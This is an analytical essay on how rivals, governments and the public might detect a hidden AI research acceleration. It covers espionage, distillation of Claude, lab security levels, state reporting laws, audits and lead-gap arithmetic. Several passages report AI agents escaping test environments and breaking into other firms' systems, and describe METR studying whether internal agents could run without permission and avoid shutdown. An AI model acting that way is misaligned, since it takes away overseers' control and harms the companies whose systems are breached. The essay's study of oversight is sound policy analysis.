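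Stealing the weights would also help a rival most, because it could then run the same AI researchers as the leader. If both had the same number of chips and the rival got the model running a month after the leader did, a six-month lead might shrink to little more than a month. The rival would still have to rediscover the methods behind the model. If it had a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. By the formula Cotra used for Anthropic, its software would then improve a tenth as fast, and the gap would start to widen again immediately.

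### Recruits, intruders and suppliers

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of methods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

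Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after the first uploads. A jury found him guilty on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, and the FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. That August, the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge also wrote that there was no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

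The seven theft counts stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

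Even with the files, the accounts and an 11-day trial, prosecutors could prove that Ding stole the documents but not that the theft served a state. An analyst trying to work out what Beijing has learned about Google therefore can't safely assume that it has seen the documents, or that it hasn't. The documents would also be more useful for building a large computer than for judging how fast Google's research was moving.

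In a more recent case, federal prosecutors in 2026 charged a former OpenAI product engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the allegation is true, the recorder could have picked up what executives believe about their lead and what they plan to do with it, which stolen files would not contain.

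Intruders can work from another country and take much more at once. Harris and Harris attribute several earlier intrusions to Chinese groups, including phishing emails to OpenAI's staff and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened encrypted customer data in the cloud. They also link to a news report of a hack that exposed internal secrets at OpenAI and became public about a year later. If other companies are as slow to disclose break-ins, the public list of cases is always out of date.

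Some intruders may want only to use a model. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was investigating claims that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos. If the claims are true, those people could measure the capabilities of a model that most of Anthropic's customers couldn't buy, even without its weights.

Spies can also work through suppliers, though this is slower. American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, and Harris and Harris warn that a supplier could build surveillance into many of them. Tschirhart and Stockton write that specialists can also study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. A compromised server or network switch would reveal far more than power readings, but someone has to plant it months or years before there is anything useful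 to collect.

The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports a November warning from US intelligence that China is mobilizing government, private firms and ordinary citizens to obtain AI and chip technology, by methods including hacking and honey traps. The warning describes China's efforts, which are easier to document than its successes because a spy who succeeds leaves no court case.

### Copying a model through its answers

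A competitor can copy a model that is for sale without breaking in, by using distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor can do it by asking the stronger model many thousands of questions about one skill, such as programming, and training on the replies. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work or write practice tasks for it.

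Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer vision |
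| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April 2026 accused Chinese actors of copying on an industrial scale. On September 8, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence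 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that this doesn't mean it directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to play up the problem, since they support export controls, and copying helps explain why Chinese models have done well despite those controls. But the accounts of who copied what are specific enough that large-scale copying almost certainly took place.

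Copying a leader's models through distillation limits its lead only while it keeps selling its best ones. Suppose a company releases each model four months after its staff get it, and a rival needs three months to copy what it can. The rival is then at least seven months behind in the skills it copies. If the leader's pace quadruples, that seven-month gap equals 28 months of progress at the old rate. If the leader stops releasing its best models, as Anthropic did with Model 2, the rival has nothing new to copy. Distillation would therefore fail in the kind of takeoff where catching up would matter most.

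Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers skills without the research behind them. A Chinese model that has learned programming from Claude may score close to Claude even though its developer could not have made the next advance alone. Anthropic complains that observers mistake such progress for innovation, but observers could also overlook real research ability in a company that copies.

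A company whose model is being copied can also learn what the copier is building. Anthropic caught MiniMax, a Chinese rival, while the copying was still going on and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could see from its own logs which skills MiniMax wanted to copy. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A victim can also respond with deception. The three agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter what they send to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web warns that innocent customers could get worse answers without knowing it. A rival that used the same accounts to judge the leader would be measuring a model that the leader had deliberately made worse.

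### How well the laboratories are guarded

The usual scale for security against this kind of theft comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which sets out five levels. The first keeps out hobbyists and untargeted attacks. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable state groups, which Tschirhart and Stockton describe as organizations of a thousand or more people running operations that last for years. These groups attack the network while also recruiting the target's staff at all ranks and tampering with equipment before it arrives.

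Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND work, told Tschirhart and Stockton that a national AI project would need the fifth security level, with heavily fortified data centers, weights held on servers with no outside connection, and parts from vetted suppliers. No such protection exists for a model that people can use over the internet. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it. Researchers have already recovered pieces of one OpenAI model by sending it queries.

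Nevo also said that these rules would affect only small groups, because most staff at an AI company don't need to read the full weights of its best model. That makes the fifth level, the top of RAND's scale, more practical, but it leaves news of an acceleration almost unprotected. Hundreds of people who never work with the weights would still notice that experiments that used to take a week now took a day, and any of them could mention it outside the company.

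Harris and Harris give the bleakest assessment. After a year-long investigation and interviews with more than a hundred specialists, they concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. In their earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

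A joke and some anonymous interviews are not strong evidence for "almost certainly", and Harris and Harris have a reason to stress the danger because they argue for a secure national project. They don't identify a stolen model. If Chinese companies had regularly received the weights of the best American models, it would be odd for them to use thousands of fake accounts to copy the same American developers' products. Perhaps Chinese intelligence has stolen weights and keeps them from commercial firms, since a public model that resembled an American one too closely would reveal the theft. It seems at least as likely that spies have had much more success with conversations and documents than with weights.

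Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that most American companies had improved their security somewhat, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese operations. A year later, Mahmood told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods. The White House has since committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. An outsider can't judge from any of this how secure a particular company is.

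Screening staff would help, but background checks can take years, and a company that turned away everyone Beijing could pressure would lose much of the talent that produced its lead. By one measure that Tschirhart and Stockton cite, nearly half of the best AI researchers come originally from China. Harris and Harris warn that Beijing puts pressure on people, including some American citizens, through family and money in China. This makes certain employees easier to threaten, though not disloyal.

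### Why human sources may matter more

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human spies will become more important as AI takes over more of the work of watching and listening. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who once recruited and handled agents for the CIA, writes in a personal capacity and argues for what spies should do, without revealing what they are doing now.

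The argument is partly economic. When anyone can buy a satellite image with 30-centimeter detail and have software analyze it, nobody gains much of an advantage from doing so. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models made fortunes, but now every serious gambler has one, so the edge comes from noticing that a horse looks unwell. Epoch AI's public directory of data centers has similarly reduced the advantage of knowing secrets about AI hardware. Knowledge of how a company uses its chips and what its leaders intend remains scarce.

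The other part is about fakes. Mulligan imagines a country that has AI generate ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one of interest to foreign spies. A call picked at random would have a 9% chance of being genuine, and a large interception program could do more harm than good. An agent who knew which calls had taken place could make the program useful again, even without knowing what anyone said. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be thousands of invented experiment reports, some showing a breakthrough and most showing none.

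Human sources can fabricate intelligence too. An agent who has lost access but still wants to be paid can give a language model the names of colleagues and some old reports, and get back plausible new secrets. Handlers may not notice, because many of them, Mulligan thinks, wouldn't recognize important AI information when they heard it. If an agent mentioned that a laboratory had halved the cost of its experiments, they might not realize that it mattered. Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all handlers, with technical experts at headquarters.

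AI researchers may also be unusual recruits. Many have mixed feelings about their work, and Mulligan suggests that some who don't care which country wins might respond to an appeal about the dangers of AI. An automated takeoff would probably increase their number at first, because more researchers would see things that frightened them.

Later, a software takeoff could leave spies few people to recruit. Mulligan accepts that human intelligence loses value when fewer humans have access to the secrets, and a software takeoff replaces human researchers. Automation would also make it easier to restrict each researcher to part of the work. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, the army fenced people in and forbade them to discuss their work outside a small circle. Researchers dislike such rules, which also slow them down because nobody can build on an idea they haven't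 heard. AI systems that do research don't change jobs or complain to friends, and a company can decide what each copy gets to read, so only the people who judge the results would need to see the whole project.

Despite the security at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union, while Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945. Harris and Harris think the Chinese government may similarly know more about OpenAI's advances at times than the US government does.

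### The DeepSeek surprise

An AI advance can surprise a rival even when there is hardly a secret to steal, so getting hold of secrets may not be the hard part. In December 2024, DeepSeek published a long technical report on a model called V3, including the $5.6 million cost of its training run. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with a paper on the method and weights that anyone could download. American share prices fell sharply. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes the intelligence news site The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading AI developers.

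The Cipher Brief took this to mean that American intelligence had done some initial research but given no real warning. That may be right, but the officials' surprise doesn't prove it. Analysts could have written a warning that nobody read, and officials who did nothing have a reason to say they were surprised. Either way, V3's technical report had been public for weeks, and Microsoft had seen the suspicious traffic at OpenAI the year before. Someone needed to connect the two and explain to officials why they mattered.

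Part of the shock also came from the $5.6 million figure, which made a leading model seem cheap to build. The three agencies said in September 2026 that the figure leaves out what DeepSeek spent on data it had copied from American models. It also leaves out earlier research. So people first paid too little attention to DeepSeek and then overestimated its efficiency advantage, and both mistakes came from public information.

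DeepSeek was catching up and wanted people to notice. Finding out about a leader that was hiding its progress would be much harder. But the DeepSeek case is still evidence that a well-placed spy may not settle the matter, because a government can have a good report about a rival's software and not believe it, particularly if its officials are used to judging AI programs by their chips.

### Easier to spy on America than on China

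In the same AI Frontiers essay, Arnold argues that spying is easier for China than for the United States because security at American laboratories is lax and America's open society limits how closely its authorities can watch people. Chinese AI companies have close ties to their government, which can require their help at any time, and its security services can watch employees and visitors with few legal restraints. Mulligan's account of modern surveillance supports this. AI can now search years of camera footage for the movements of a foreign intelligence officer and anyone who crossed their path, so meeting an agent in Beijing is becoming more dangerous.

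Arnold acknowledges an important offset, which is that leading Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models for free. American analysts can study these models for as long as they need, while a Chinese analyst who wants to see inside Claude has to steal it. These open releases have probably mattered more than spying so far. American officials also seem to have found out about DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, so their access to Chinese projects is not negligible.

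But a Chinese company that releases its weights can stop at any time, and one that had pulled ahead would have a good reason to. The United States would then lose its best source of information on Chinese AI when it most needed it, and would have to rely on agents and intercepts, which are hardest to get in China. China's knowledge of American laboratories depends much less on what they choose to publish.

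A state that knows foreign spies are listening can also feed them false information. Arnold expects a leader to do this to look less advanced, since a rival is then less likely to interfere. Lying would be easiest about an acceleration, which spies would find hardest to verify. But a rival that learned of the deception might also distrust true reports. Because a leader can't tell whether a spy has come to watch or to steal, it would probably tighten security against both, even though being able to watch might reassure the rival.

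### Who would probably learn what

The cases suggest a rough answer for a lead that came from software alone. The entries are judgments about likelihood, since successful spies rarely publish their results:

| Outsider | News of an acceleration | Methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, about an American leader | Likely within months, with a poor idea of its size | Likely to get some, late and incomplete | Possible, and insiders say it has happened |
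| American rivals, about one another | Likely within weeks or months, through gossip | Some, through people who change jobs | Unlikely |
| The United States, about a Chinese leader | Uncertain | Good if published, otherwise poor | Free if released, otherwise unlikely |
| Smaller states and the public | Usually after a disclosure or leak | Only what others publish | Only open models |

The difference between knowing that a lead exists and knowing its size matters most in the top row. A Chinese official might hear from three sources that an American company's research had taken off, but not know whether it was moving at twice or ten times the old pace, or whether the three reports were independent. Twice the pace calls for more investment, while ten times might call for a confrontation. Stolen weights would answer part of the question, but stealing them takes long preparation, and the company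 would have moved past that model by the time it was running in China.

The hardest lead to detect would probably be held by a Chinese developer that stopped releasing its models, automated most of its research and let only a few dozen people see the results. It could also have good sources inside the American companies it was overtaking, and so know the size of its lead better than they did.

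## What governments and the public learn through law, auditors and insiders

A government can learn about a company on its own territory without spies, because it can ask questions and often has the power to require answers. If research at an American company accelerated sharply, the US government should therefore find out sooner and in more detail than the Chinese government. But the main American rules on advanced AI deal with catastrophes and product releases, and none requires a company to report that its research has sped up. Officials would learn of a fast-growing lead from a report about something else, or because the company chose to tell them.

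### What companies have to report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or modified model | Everyone | By release | Yes, with redactions |
| | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule | No |
| | Critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Only in anonymized yearly reports from 2027 |
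| New York's RAISE Act | Release of a new or modified model | Everyone | By release | Yes, with redactions |
| | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | No |
| | Critical safety incident | The same office | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the relevant authority if lives are at risk | Only in anonymized yearly reports from 2028 |
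| EU code of practice | Sale of a model in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | By the start of sales | Summaries, in some cases |
| White House Accord | No specific event | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline for the audit | Not required |

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summary, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

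In both states, a developer has to publish a report on a model only if it releases the model. The New York act, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for something other than developing or testing it. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers, as Anthropic did with Model 2, would never have to publish a report on that model.

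It would still have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. This requirement is the most useful one for detecting a software takeoff, which internal models would drive. But the act defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Faster research isn't on that list, so a company whose researchers were working ten times as fast could honestly conclude that its models posed no such danger, and its summary might not mention the speed-up.

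The staff who receive the summary in New York may pass it to other government agencies but don't have to. So a state financial regulator could hold the best official evidence of a takeoff without anyone in a federal intelligence agency having read it. The summaries also come three months apart. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed after full automation, software efficiency would double about eight times in that period, a gain of some 250 times.

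New York's act covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If a model takes 5 × 10^26 today, then after three doublings of efficiency its developer could train an equally capable one with about 0.6 × 10^26, and the act wouldn't cover it. Three doublings would take two years if efficiency doubles every eight months, and about a month at Davidson and Houlden's median. A leading developer would probably use most of the gain to train better models that stayed above the limit, but the models it trained with less compute to use as automated researchers might fall below it.

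The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could therefore learn that a foreign state had copied its best model and have no duty under the act to report the theft to New York.

New York also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and so does California, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A training method that gave a company its lead would be an obvious trade secret. But New York requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

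Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training, which could be well before release. This is the earliest notice in any of these rules, but it reveals only a large training run, not a better method. It also doesn't clearly apply to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. European officials have also had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Claude Mythos in early June 2026, about 14 weeks after Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview.

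### Auditors who report to the board

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required an audit every year from 2030, with a summary for the state's attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final act also leaves out the audits.

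On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brings auditors back on a voluntary basis. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check it independently, and reports the results to a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

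The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to hold the first board review by that later date. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor could learn a lot, because the accord covers models during training as well as after release. But the auditor's job is to check whether the controls work, so a company with excellent controls could pass even if its research were moving at five times its old pace. If the auditor did notice the pace, they would report it under the accord to the company's directors, who would probably already know about it.

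### What Washington hears informally

Federal officials have to rely mostly on companies' cooperation. An order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of the most powerful models before release. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' abilities in cyberattacks and defense, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The administration finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). As a result, outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the government asks companies how fast their research is going.

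Officials have strong leverage over releases. Fortune reports that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. A company that needs permission to sell its products has good reason to answer officials' questions, but less reason to volunteer information about a model it doesn't plan to sell.

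Regular testing could reveal an acceleration even if nobody reported one. If officials gave every new model from a company the same tests, they would see whether improvements were getting larger or arriving sooner. Cyber tests would be quite good for this, since they mostly measure programming, which AI research also needs. But officials would have to test internal models as well as those planned for release.

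The cryptography findings show that officials can hear about unreleased models before the public does. On December 3, two days before Anthropic and OpenAI's joint announcement, the White House said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies had an obvious reason to warn a government that uses encryption. A cheaper way to train models wouldn't endanger anyone's network, so they would feel much less pressure to report it.

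Anything they did report could quickly reach Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the task force that meets the companies about the accord. His office also oversees American intelligence on foreign AI projects, so it is one of the few places where someone could compare an American company's private account of its progress with secret information about its Chinese rivals.

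### Company thresholds and a securities filing

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is the closest thing to an alarm for a software takeoff, but the company has to decide for itself whether it has doubled its pace and whether AI is the reason. In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the securities filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the end of that week, Cotra had read METR's public assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Both statements are defensible because METR's estimate was close to a doubling and had a wide margin of error. A company in that position could honestly say for months that it was just short of the threshold.

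The filing was available to everyone at once, including rivals and foreign governments. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which makes the statement harder to dismiss as advertising. But the filing gave no figure for the pace of research, and companies fill such documents with warnings about things that might happen, so a reader could easily have overlooked this one. Anthropic wrote it because it wanted to sell shares to the public, so a company that stayed private could go through the same acceleration without filing anything.

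State law gives company thresholds some legal force. New York's attorney general will be able to seek fines from large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies can also change their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer in California can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. New York requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so outsiders would at least notice if a company loosened its threshold for accelerated research, and they might guess why.

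Nearly all the evidence about these thresholds comes from the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 argument relied substantially on unpublished material, such as its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it sees early signs of AI accelerating its own development, and that governing this requires "visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving". Such a general statement gives a government reason to pay attention, but no way to estimate how large a lead might be.

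### Seeing inside four companies at once

A lead is a difference between developers, so an outsider would be best placed to detect one if they could examine several developers at once. METR came close to this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

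METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission and avoid being shut down. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small operation of this kind but could not make it very robust. The assessment's design matters more than this finding for judging whether a lead could stay hidden. METR assessed whole companies during a fixed month, whether or not they were about to release anything, so a company could not avoid scrutiny of its best model by keeping it in-house.

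METR must have learned something about which company was ahead, but it writes that it made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". The companies might not have taken part otherwise. As a result, the one public document based on access to all four companies' internal models reveals little about the gaps between them.

Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could also withdraw from the exercise without METR telling the public. Companies could have information removed too, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. These weaknesses would matter most if one company got far ahead of the others. METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were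 neither solid nor important. It didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, which appeared on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

METR now wants research acceleration to be a standard part of such work. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers help METR study their models' alignment, their control over AI agents, and how much automation is speeding up capability growth. If several companies agreed to have this speedup studied on the same dates, METR would have most of what it needed to measure a lead, though the companies would still decide whether it could publish the result.

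### Letters and subpoenas

American authorities can force a company to hand over information, and in 2026 they began to do so. The Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In August, 51 House Democrats had written to both companies and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

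Visible trouble came first in each case. The House members wrote because AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. An acceleration without such incidents would leave no victim to complain and might never prompt an investigation.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave legislators a different reason to ask. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agreed that Congress should want the full report and everything else the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject. This could work well because Congress would know exactly which document to demand. But it knows about the document only because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish a redacted version. If a company refused such an assessment, Congress would have to ask more general questions, which the company's lawyers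 could more easily answer narrowly.

Foreign legislators have less leverage. On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on the company's behalf a week later, citing the commercial reasons already given for the redactions. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, works with Anthropic to test its models, so British officials may know more about those models than the members of Parliament who are supposed to oversee AI policy.

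### Employees who speak up

If a company concealed an acceleration, its employees could still report it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees for reporting certain concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law also requires large developers to let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company.

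The protection is narrow, though, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who notices the acceleration and thinks the government should know may not be covered, even if they are right, because faster research is not in itself a specific danger and the company may have broken no law. The anonymous internal channel wouldn't help either, because the company already knows how fast its research is going.

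Journalists are not on the list of people who can receive protected disclosures, and reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. A protected disclosure would therefore inform a few officials, who would decide whether to tell anyone else. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. An engineer who wanted the public to know would probably have to leak the information, risking their career and perhaps a lawsuit.

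### When a state runs the project

Most of these channels depend on a private company being in the lead. New York's act defines a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, and it excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the federal government took over a leading project, the act would not require it to report on the project. Officials could also classify the results, and an employee who revealed them might face prison. The public, state regulators and allied governments would learn less than they do now, though a few members of Congress with security clearances might learn more.

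Outsiders already have very little of this kind of access to Chinese developers, whether or not the state is involved. METR lists most of its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but it did all its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. It could test what those companies had released, but it had no internal models, research records or staff interviews to compare with what it saw at Anthropic. The Chinese government can get such information from its own companies and has no duty to share it. Outsiders could therefore see an American company speed up but miss a Chinese one doing the same, and the US government might overestimate its country's lead.

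## Whether discovery would come in time

If research at a leading company took off, somebody outside would probably notice within months. Whether that was soon enough would depend on how far the company got in the meantime. One way to measure this is in months of ordinary progress, meaning what a developer achieves in a month at the pace before the takeoff. Suppose the leader makes m months of ordinary progress every month while its rival makes one. L is the number of months between the start of the acceleration and the moment the rival's response takes effect, so it includes both the detection lag and the response lag. Then

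gap = initial lead + (m − 1) × L

With an initial lead of three months and an L of six, the gap is 9 months at m = 2, 15 at m = 3 and 57 at m = 10. The rival can shrink it by speeding up its own research, by picking up leaked methods or by responding sooner:

| Gap when the response takes effect, in months of ordinary progress | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its ordinary pace, L = 6 | 9 | 15 | 57 |
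| Rival matches the leader's pace after three months | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| A third of the leader's extra progress leaks at once | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L falls to 2 | 5 | 7 | 21 |

At twice the ordinary pace (m = 2), roughly what METR found at Anthropic, a rival can respond slowly, because a full year's delay adds only a year to the lead. To keep the added lead under a year, the rival must respond within six months at m = 3 and within about 40 days at m = 10. Outsiders waited nine months to a year for confirmation of the accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic. At m = 10, a year's delay would add nine years of ordinary progress to the lead.

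Leaks help less if they arrive late. With a two-month delay, a leader at m = 10 would stay ahead by 20 months of ordinary progress.

### When the pace keeps rising

In a real takeoff, m would change from month to month. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast it could rise after full automation. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives an r of about 1.4. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate, and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months the pace has risen more than tenfold. For a leader that starts three months ahead of a rival at the ordinary pace, and counting only software, their figures imply:

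| Months since full automation | Leader's pace, compared with the start | Lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.7 times | 4 |
| 12.5 | 3 times | 8.5 |
| 16 | 7 times | 18.5 |
| 17 | 12 times | 26 |

A six-month delay at the beginning adds less than one month to the lead, while a delay from month 11 to month 17 adds about 18 months. A rival that starts responding early can therefore be slow without falling much further behind. But a rival would have little to notice early on. After eight months the leader's pace is 1.7 times the old one, and METR had trouble measuring a change of about that size precisely, even with Anthropic's help.

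The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, which would slow the leader. It also starts from today's pace and omits the jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when a company suddenly gets hundreds of times as much research labor. That jump would largely eliminate the slow first year.

### Where the months go

A government has to collect a sign of the acceleration, work out what it means, convince its leaders, and then do something that changes the outcome. All of this counts towards L.

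The first Soviet atomic test, in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, was about as easy to detect as a secret breakthrough can be. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters over the following days and weeks, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. Even so, some "high-level doubters" in Washington did not believe it, or did not want to, until they had seen corroborating intelligence, as Iskander Rehman of RAND recounts in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Washington took 25 days to establish and announce what had happened, well over half of the 40 days a rival would have at m = 10.

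Signs of an AI acceleration would probably take longer to interpret, because most have several innocent explanations. DeepSeek had published its technical report weeks before its next model surprised officials. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report standard indicators, such as AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Analysts would then know in advance what to look for and have earlier figures for comparison.

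Leaders may be the slowest to react. No policymaker has dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Spending a day rehearsing a crisis might make them easier to persuade when a real report arrives. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis and they have to work out what it means for the United States.

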